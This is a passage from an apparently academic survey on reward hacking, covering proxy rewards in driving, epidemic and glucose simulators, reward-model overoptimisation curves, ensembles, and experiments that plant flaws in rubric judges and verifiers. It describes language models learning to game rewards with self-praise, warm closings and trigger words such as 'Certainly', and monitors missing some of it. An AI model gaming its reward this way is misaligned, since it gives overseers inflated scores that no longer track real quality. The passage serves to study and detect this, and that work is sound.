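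Both descriptions are right. The causal one explains how the policy raised average speed, and the extremal one helps explain why the damage was so large. The time in seconds a car needs to travel one kilometre is 1,000 divided by its speed in metres per second. Between 24 and 26 m/s, a straight line fits this relationship almost perfectly, so average speed is a good guide to average time. But near zero, a small loss of speed adds enormously to the time.

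The correlation also depends on whose driving it is measured on. Pan and colleagues measured it in 30 simulated runs, using policies from early in training and from the point of highest proxy reward. Average speed on the ramp road was their only proxy with a negative correlation. Most of the others kept a strong positive correlation, even though the true reward fell under some of them. A designer who checked the correlation on ordinary human driving before training would have found no problem even with average speed.

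### Wrong weights and missing terms

Misweighting fits the regressional mechanism only loosely, because a misweighted formula contains no random noise. If the formula penalises acceleration too little, the gap between the proxy and true rewards is a fixed multiple of the acceleration, so it is the same whenever the cars drive the same way. As in the regressional mechanism, selecting policies for a high proxy reward also favours policies with a large gap, which here means rough driving. But the true reward fell when the proxy penalised lane changes too little, which independent normal noise can't explain.

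The regressional model has no trade-off between the terms of the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study trade-offs in a model of incomplete proxies. A person values several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. They prove that if the optimisation settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could get a higher score by moving some of its resources to an attribute that the proxy counts, so it would not have finished optimising.

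This needn't be bad, since the gains may outweigh the losses. Their example of a recommender shows how the balance can change. The true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers find the last two attributes hard to measure, so the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement. The numbers below assume that no attribute can fall below zero and that the recommender starts with high diversity and well-being.

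| State | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Best for true utility | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up 0.1 of diversity allows about 0.2 more revenue, which is a worthwhile trade. At the best state, the gain and the loss are equal in value. Beyond it, each further gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity lost, but the proxy still rises. True reward therefore follows the familiar curve, rising and then falling, even with no noise in the measurement.

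The same example can be used for a proxy that has all four terms but the wrong weights, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't use it this way. Suppose revenue and engagement count double. The proxy is then highest when those two are at about 6.3 and the other two at about 3.2, which gives a true utility of 19.0. The recommender may pass through the best state on the way and lose some of the gain, but true utility still ends slightly higher than it started. Compared with the best state, these weights lower true utility by one point, while leaving the other two terms out lowers it by almost six. Leaving a term out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and the loss grows as the weight approaches zero.

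In that example the loss is limited because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can otherwise exceed any limit if every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad, and at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. Under those conditions, the designers can't avoid the problem by choosing a better partial list. They could keep revising the list as the world changes, or prevent the system from affecting any attribute not on the list. In the model, revising the list works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Preventing effects on unlisted attributes requires the system to protect things that nobody has specified.

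The epidemic proxy covered public health and the economy but left out a term for political cost, which the true reward included. Larger policies tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But they tightened them while hospitals showed few signs of an outbreak, and Pan and colleagues argue that people may resist strict rules when they see no clear reason for them. The failure is best seen as extremal, because the proxy was adequate while restrictions followed visible illness and became misleading when the policy learned to act in advance.

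Pan and colleagues call this error ontological, but it could just as easily be called a misweighting with a weight of zero. For a later version of the environment, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists a weight of 10 for infections in both rewards and the same weight for political cost in the true reward only. Neither definition quite fits, because the proxy leaves out political cost altogether, whereas a misweighted proxy should have all the right terms and an ontological one should measure political cost by some other quantity.

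A scope error is also an omission, but of places or times instead of whole attributes. For example, a proxy might measure speed only near the merge and leave out speeds further back. Speeds near the merge and elsewhere usually rise and fall together, so the proxy is a reasonable guide to ordinary traffic. But a policy could raise the proxy score by holding cars back before they reach the monitored stretch. The proxy would not register the harm there, just as an evaluator who sees only part of a policy's work would miss harm in the rest. This failure is extremal because it happens outside ordinary traffic.

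The glucose policy failed in the same way, but gradually. Its proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Some extra insulin can save money by preventing emergencies. Pan and colleagues assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so each avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger policies lowered the risk further but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. As in the recommender example, a trade that was worthwhile at first became too expensive, and the proxy did not reflect the change.

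### Where the true reward turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation of the turning point that covers both wrong weights and missing terms. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. A policy's total reward is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore corresponds to the direction in this space in which the total rises fastest.

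Training on a proxy roughly means moving the point in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises too. Eventually the point reaches a face of the shape. It then slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

In a simplified example, a robot delivers its parcel with frequency x and speeds with frequency y, each between 0 and 1. The true reward is 2x − y, but the designer treats speeding as a sign of good service and uses the proxy 2x + y. Starting from x = y = 0, the proxy rises fastest when x increases twice as fast as y.

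| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliveries reach their limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The true reward rises as long as the robot can deliver more parcels. Once it can't, it can raise the proxy only by speeding more often.

When the policy reaches a face, the true reward starts to fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. In the robot example, those angles are about 53 and 27 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the second angle shrinks as the policy moves from face to face, which is why more optimisation raises the risk of a drop. A proxy that points almost the same way as the true reward is less likely to cause one.

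To find out how common such drops are, they generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. We can't use this figure to estimate how often the proxies that people write would fail, because nobody wrote these proxies for a purpose. But the result shows that the true reward can rise and then fall without noisy measurements or an unusual environment.

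The explanation also suggests when to stop training. If designers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can stop before any reward within that angle would begin to fall. Stopping this early prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.

This geometry supports reading misweighting as an extremal failure when the true reward falls. The wrong weights hardly matter while the policy can still improve every term at once. Once it reaches a limit, it has to trade one term for another, and the relationship between proxy and goal changes. The geometry may also help explain the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues saw. In a two-state environment, Karwowski and colleagues found that a small change in the proxy could make the best policy jump from one corner of the shape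 to another. Demski and Garrabrant also associate extremal failures with sharp changes in behaviour as a system is scaled up. But Pan and colleagues kept the proxy fixed and changed the size of the network, so the geometry alone doesn't explain why the switch came at a particular size.

A small error can still do great damage in the wrong environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses proxies that reward a step toward the goal as if it were valuable in itself. Designers often add such rewards deliberately, because a policy learns faster if it doesn't have to wait for the final result. In the paper's example, a policy must pass through an intermediate state, losing 1 unit of reward, to reach a goal with a large reward. It then spends a long time in a neutral state before it can try again.

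Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each round trip takes about 100 steps, so the trips earn about 0.2 per step. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for being in the intermediate state, the policy can earn 1 per step by staying there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. The added reward is only a twentieth of the goal's value, but the policy can collect it at every step and can reach the goal only about once every 100 steps. None of the three types of error quite describes this mistake. Its mechanism is causal, because the intermediate state is useful only as a route to the goal, and the policy stays there without going any further.

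### Cases that are hard to classify

In one of Pan and colleagues' versions of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. The table lists this proxy as harmless. Larger networks did shoot less, but they also flew better and survived much longer, and the game gives points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. Some policies, however, found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which let them survive without shooting or going anywhere.

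Nobody had planned this exploit. Surviving long normally requires skilful flying, which also earns points, but the bug made survival possible without the skill. This is a causal failure of the kind that Manheim expected limited test environments to miss. A complicated simulator can contain such exploits even when its designers have written down both rewards exactly. Finding them depends on someone looking at what the policies do, because the general trend in the true reward showed no sign of this one.

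The other Riverraid proxy penalised rough movement too little. The true reward did not fall as the network grew, so Pan and colleagues also list this proxy as harmless. But when they trained a policy for longer, its true reward rose and then declined. An entry of "No" in the table therefore means only that larger networks did not lower the true reward over the sizes tested, and other kinds of optimisation could still lower it.

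The results for the ramp road also seem hard to reconcile. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for detecting harmful policies, and one of them judged whether each policy's true reward was acceptable. Seven of the ten policies trained on a misweighted proxy for that road were judged problematic. The proxy appears to be the one that penalises acceleration too little, which is harmless according to their main results. The policies were judged relative to one another, which may explain some of the difference. A policy can score poorly by comparison even if larger networks don't do systematically worse.

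Researchers disagree about which reward is the proxy in the glucose environment. Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, so cost was the true reward and health risk the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the two, as did Liu and colleagues. With cost as the proxy, optimising it let the simulated patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range, and the penalty for health risk became about eight times that of the original policy. Each quantity is a bad substitute for the other. Which one contains the error can't be determined from the formulas alone, because it depends on what the designer wants.

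Liu and colleagues say their wider set of five environments also covers all three types, but they don't assign any of the five to misweighting, and they call the traffic, epidemic and glucose proxies ontological. In the traffic and epidemic environments, they test finished policies against 1,000 sampled sets of weights at each of several levels of correlation with the proxy, rather than training on a misweighted proxy. This shows more of what wrong weights can do than a single example would, but it requires knowing which terms belong in the reward.

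Liu and colleagues class the remaining two environments as scope errors, but neither fits well. In one, a version of the tomato-watering world, the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a particular spot. This rewards something irrelevant rather than overlooking part of the garden, and the policy can collect the bonus without watering anything. The other is a language-model task that uses a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. Liu and colleagues call this a scope error because the small model has less capacity to evaluate answers. But the small model scores every answer, and its mistakes depend on what it learned from the comparisons in its training data. The classification was meant for hand-written formulas and not for mistakes of this kind.

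## What error separates a learned reward model from a synthetic gold one?

A learned reward model is a network with millions or billions of parameters, so it has no list of terms to check against the true reward, and its error appears only in the scores it gives. Fitting error is the difference between those scores and the scores of the evaluator whose labels the model learned from. It is hard to measure with human evaluators, because people usually report which answer they prefer and not by how much. Gao and colleagues could measure it for every answer because their evaluator was also a reward model.

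### From gold labels to an optimised policy

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. The starting policy, trained on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

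They optimised answers against one proxy at a time, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays fixed and writes n answers to a prompt, and the answer with the highest proxy score becomes the output.

Both methods move the output away from the starting policy. To calculate the KL divergence, divide each answer's probability under the optimised policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithm of this ratio over the optimised policy's answers. Best-of-n allows a shortcut. Rank the starting policy's possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank u of one random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while the rank of the best of n answers has the density nuⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is

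KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many answers add only about 4 units of divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a policy has two equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to repeat an answer among the n samples, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers.

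### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. Two formulas then fitted the average gold score, R:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and can change with the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

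| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gold score returns to zero | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 (d = 2.5), which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. It returns to zero at a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n experiments can therefore show the gold score starting to fall, but they can rarely sample enough answers to show it returning to zero.

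Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Their reinforcement-learning formula can't be correct near the origin, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In several of Pan and colleagues' simulators, by contrast, larger policies earned less true reward. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

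### Error without noisy raters

The labels in this experiment were deterministic, because the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues had tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities based on the scores, but the results were noisier. The main experiment therefore had none of the label noise that careless or inconsistent raters introduce, so the fitting error must have come from finite data, the proxies' limited capacity, and the shift toward answers unlike most of those in the training data.

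Finite data limited how well the proxies predicted held-out labels, and their test loss, which measures this error, fell much more with new comparisons than with repeated ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

The shift arises even in best-of-n, where the starting policy could have written every output. The 90,000 training pairs contained 180,000 answers. With n = 1,000, the chosen answer typically ranks in about the top thousandth for its prompt, and we would expect about 180 training answers to rank that high for theirs. With n = 60,000, we would expect only three, so the proxy's training data included almost no labelled answers of the kind it is choosing among.

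### Does the decline reveal an extremal error?

Gao and colleagues interpreted the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, but faster than the linear part of the gold score, and they attributed this difference in slope to regressional error. They attributed the gold score's decline, and so most of the β term, to extremal error. Causal error, such as a proxy's learned preference for long answers, would look like regressional error in these curves. They set adversarial error aside, but warned that the formulas might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy.

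Gao and colleagues reached the extremal explanation largely by elimination. If gold scores are normally distributed, independent noise that is normal or confined to a narrow range can't make them fall as the proxy score rises. Gold scores did fall, so either the noise violated these assumptions or another mechanism caused the fall. They acknowledged both possibilities but ran no experiment to distinguish them.

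Independent noise with a heavy tail could also make the gold score fall, but choosing answers by proxy score alone would not then push the average gold score below its starting value. If the error is independent of the gold score, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to exceed any given proxy score. This is true even in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues analysed. Both of Gao and colleagues' curves eventually fall below their starting value of zero, so if they hold that far, the proxy's errors must tend to be larger on worse answers. The data from near the peak can't settle this.

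The shape of the best-of-n curve is also weak evidence of a mechanism, because a much more general argument leads to the same shape. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study exponential tilting, which makes each answer more or less likely according to its proxy score and is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They prove that for small amounts of tilting the average gain in quality is approximately

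A√KL + B × KL.

This is the best-of-n curve with A = α and B = −β. A is √2 times the covariance of quality and proxy score, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy score. B reflects how the relationship between quality and proxy score bends, and it is zero if they are jointly normal. Both coefficients depend only on answers from before optimisation, so a negative B does not show that optimisation has reached unfamiliar kinds of answers.

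For example, suppose proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, and answers with proxy score z have an average gold score of

0.5z − 0.05(z² − 1).

Tilting that raises the average proxy score to s produces a KL divergence of s²/2 and changes the average gold score by 0.5s − 0.05s². In terms of the divergence, the gain is 0.71√KL − 0.10 × KL, which peaks at a divergence of 12.5. The relationship between proxy and gold here is a gentle curve that stays fixed throughout, and a researcher with enough gold scores could detect the curvature before optimising anything. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably still call the failure extremal, because it resembles their case of a simplification that works in the usual range and misleads at the edge.

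Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a divergence of 0.10, and the best-of-n formula gives a divergence of 0.19 even for n = 2. Their result therefore can't explain measurements at a divergence of 10. But it does mean that fitting this kind of curve to the data doesn't identify the cause of the decline.

Finite data can't be the whole cause of the decline in gold score either. In the mathematical model of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given all the comparisons. Demski and Garrabrant recommend this correction for regressional error. For any policy that sees only the comparisons and the prompt, the expected gold score then equals the expected proxy score, so raising one raises the other. Too little data limits how much optimising this proxy can raise the expected gold score, but more optimisation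 never lowers it. A decline therefore requires a proxy whose scores differ from the ideal ones, perhaps because the network is too small or because its scores don't account for how little data there is on rare answers.

Proxies that do well on ordinary answers but badly under optimisation are better evidence for the extremal explanation. Gao and colleagues had suspected that two proxies with equal test loss would resist optimisation equally well, and found weak support for this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a different pattern in creative writing. The proxies were language models that compared two stories, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The researchers trained policies on the proxies' choices and rated the resulting stories with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model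 more often on human-written stories, but policies trained on the direct proxies reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons.

An early version of one reasoning proxy agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs and produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. The errors that made the later policy worse evidently did not show up in ordinary pairs. Raychev and colleagues say this result is consistent with a shift in the kind of stories the proxy had to judge, but they do not claim to have identified the cause. The researchers also trained the reasoning and direct proxies differently.

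### Noisy labels and ensembles

In real data, people often disagree about which answer is better. To imitate this, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment both with the gold model's original labels and with 25% of them flipped at random. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They trained five proxies rather than one, using identical data and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

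They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, all three methods did better than a typical single proxy. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement removed the decline in gold score, but averaging still led to a decline when the labels were noisy.

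All five proxies had the same size, data and labels, so any disagreement among them came from randomness in training. If taking the lowest of their five scores prevents a decline, the errors that caused it can't be common to all five. This is consistent with networks giving similar scores to familiar answers and different scores to rare ones, but it doesn't prove that they do, because combining five independently noisy measurements would also help.

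In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. Some of the errors exploited during reinforcement learning may therefore be common to all five proxies. A worse answer could then get a high score from all of them, and no way of combining the scores would reveal that it was worse.

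*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes a more realistic kind of noise. A gold model with 70 billion parameters scored both answers in each pair, and the probability of preferring the first was

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two gold scores. If the scores differ by 2, the label is wrong about 12% of the time, and if they differ by 0.2, about 45% of the time. This procedure changed 33.6% of the labels, mostly in close cases. Coste and colleagues' noise, by contrast, was just as likely to reverse an obvious choice as a close one.

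In both schemes, the better answer still wins more often than it loses, so a sufficiently capable proxy could learn the correct ranking with enough comparisons. Random noise therefore slows learning but, unlike a rater with a consistent bias, doesn't teach the proxy to prefer the wrong thing.

The 2026 study also asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Its theory gives a ceiling that grows roughly as

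√min(log M, K),

where K is the permitted KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normally distributed scores rises very slowly as their number grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%.

The researchers tested this with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, choosing from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score at any level of optimisation. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and a line in log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favour either. With noisy labels, log M fitted very slightly better for that proxy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fitted significantly better. The theory predicts how high the gold score can rise but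 does not derive the decline that follows, so it does not explain Gao and colleagues' β term.

Some later experiments found no decline. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found the familiar rise and fall during reinforcement learning with an ordinary proxy, but no clear reward hacking with a stronger 7-billion-parameter model and prompts from outside the training distribution. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found no rise and fall in best-of-n up to n = 256, a divergence of about 4.5. With a better proxy or a lighter search, optimization may stop before the peak.

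### When proxy and gold make the same mistakes

Gao and colleagues worried that their results might not transfer to human preferences because reward models correlate strongly with one another. Their gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 architecture. If a proxy and a gold model both overrate confident nonsense, the shared error cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The measured fitting error would then be smaller than the proxy's error relative to human preferences.

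In one of the paper's examples, the gold model makes a mistake. The prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose from increasingly large sets of answers.

| Answers to choose from | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
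| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado answer is a fitting error, because the proxy rated it highly and the gold model did not. The pothole answer doesn't count as an error, because the gold model scored it higher than the sponge, the riddle's usual answer. One prompt isn't enough to tell how common such cases are, and Gao and colleagues note that individual questions don't follow the average trend closely.

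Using models from different families may reduce the overlap. The 2026 scaling study used a Llama gold model and Qwen proxies. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen models throughout, and their gold model, like the proxies that did best, chose between stories without reasoning first. They suggest that under optimisation these models might increasingly share preferences inherited from the original Qwen models. Part of those proxies' advantage would then come from resembling the gold model instead of from better writing.

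A second judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories from two settings to check for this advantage. According to the gold model, the policies trained by direct proxies led by 135 and 269 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, which would normally mean winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons. The second judge preferred their stories in 17 of 40 pairs in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second, or 52.5% overall. The sample is too small to show which judge was right, but it gives little support to the gold model's large margins. In the first setting, 94% of the stories from the direct proxy's policy at its peak began with the same line, yet the policy evidently still got a high gold rating.

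Checks with other models can be more reassuring. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, two gold models correlated at 0.925 on reference outputs, and a separate judge agreed with the gold reward on 87.0% of the pairs it decided. But agreement on reference outputs doesn't guarantee agreement on optimised ones, because optimisation selects the answers on which a proxy is most likely to be wrong. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistake.

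None of these studies asked people to rate the outputs of strongly optimised policies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes an experiment in what it calls a non-synthetic setting, but it uses OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of human raters because human evaluation was too expensive and too slow to follow training. Choi and colleagues did use human ratings as the true reward for summaries, translations and stories, but they only reweighted existing texts, within their small limit on divergence. When they trained a policy, they went back to scoring it with a reward model.

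## What does planting a known error in the reward show?

In the experiments with gold reward models, nobody chose the proxy's errors, so researchers had to infer what had gone wrong from the shapes of two curves. Planting an error removes much of this guesswork. Experimenters add one flaw of their own design to a reward they trust, then train a policy on the result. They keep scoring the policy's answers with the unmodified reward, so they can see when the policy begins to exploit the flaw and how much that lowers the score.

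*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced an environment of this kind, called CHERRL, in which a language model judges answers against a rubric. The reward is

proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × b.

An ordinary judge gives each answer a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if it detects a chosen feature in the answer, and to 0 otherwise. The average gap between the proxy and clean scores is therefore half the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.1 means 20% of answers have it.

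The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and on medical questions from HealthBench. For each dataset, they planted four features in the reward, one per run: particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid layout, such as three sections with headings. The model learned to exploit the planted feature in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to exploit warm closings on VerInstruct or rigid layouts on HealthBench, probably because each feature was rare in answers to that dataset to begin with.

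The researchers counted hacking as starting at the first step where the score gap passed a threshold and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. The last column uses IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others.

| Training data | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
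|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

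### Why training finds some flaws sooner

The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature appearing in good answers with its odds in the other answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An answer counted as good if its clean score was above 0.5. Suppose 20% of good answers and 30% of the others contain self-praise. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 among good answers and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 among the others, so the odds ratio is about 0.58. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

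Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. Across the two datasets, the one exception was particular words on VerInstruct, which had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset. The researchers suggest that training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, including incidental phrases. A feature that accompanies good answers therefore spreads with them, while one that accompanies poor answers has to overcome the clean score. Six runs are too few to separate this effect from that of the feature's initial frequency, which the odds ratio doesn't measure.

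A larger bonus also made hacking start earlier. When the bonus rewarded particular words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. How fast a feature spread after that seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid layout in 66% of trials and the others in at least 95%. In training, the layout's share took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

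Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Self-praise, which the policy was slowest to exploit, did the most damage, leaving both scores well below those levels. The other two HealthBench runs ended slightly above 42.8 but lost most of the improvement that training without a planted bias produced. If we treat the benchmark as the true reward, those two runs would not be hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

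The mechanism here is causal, because adding a warm closing to a medical answer raises the proxy score without making the advice any better. Choosing existing answers with warm closings would have done little harm, since such closings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones.

Because the onset of hacking is known, researchers can also use these runs to test detection methods. A monitor that read samples from separate training steps, including the model's reasoning, missed three of the six cases. An agent that compared early and late answers found all six without access to the clean scores, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average.

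### Random and systematic errors

Researchers can also plant errors in a verifier, which only accepts or rejects an answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They distinguish random verifier errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword.

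Suppose a verifier makes random errors, accepting a wrong answer with probability p and rejecting a correct one with probability q. Correct answers then earn 1 − q on average and wrong answers earn p, so being correct is worth

1 − p − q.

If the verifier accepts half of all wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, a correct answer receives on average 0.5 more reward than a wrong one, instead of 1 more. Learning slows down, but answering correctly more often is still the only way for the policy to raise its average reward.

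A systematic false positive gives the policy another way to earn the reward. If the verifier accepts any answer that contains the word "Certainly", a wrong answer with that word earns as much as a correct one. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once all the answers contain "Certainly", they all score 1, so none is reinforced and the policy stops learning.

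The table gives the percentage of test questions that each trained model answered correctly in a single attempt. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
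| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two keywords had very different effects because each came with its own style of answer. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly continued with ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced something that looked like code and then made up its output. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced a habit that gave wrong answers, and the models lost the ability they started with.

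Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it are, according to the exact verifier. In further experiments with three-word phrases as triggers, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's answers, and rewarding it reduced the final true reward to 0.02. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the final true reward was 0.89. Rewarding it had little effect because the policy learned to answer correctly without the phrase, which became rarer during training. With phrases that had a positive conditional advantage, the true reward usually levelled off between these two results.

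Conditional advantage and CHERRL's odds ratio both measure whether a feature accompanies good answers before the policy exploits it. The two sets of experiments suggest that flaws which accompany bad answers are harder for the policy to find than flaws which accompany good ones, but do more damage if it finds them. Self-praise in CHERRL fits this pattern, with the lowest odds ratios, the latest onsets and the largest losses.

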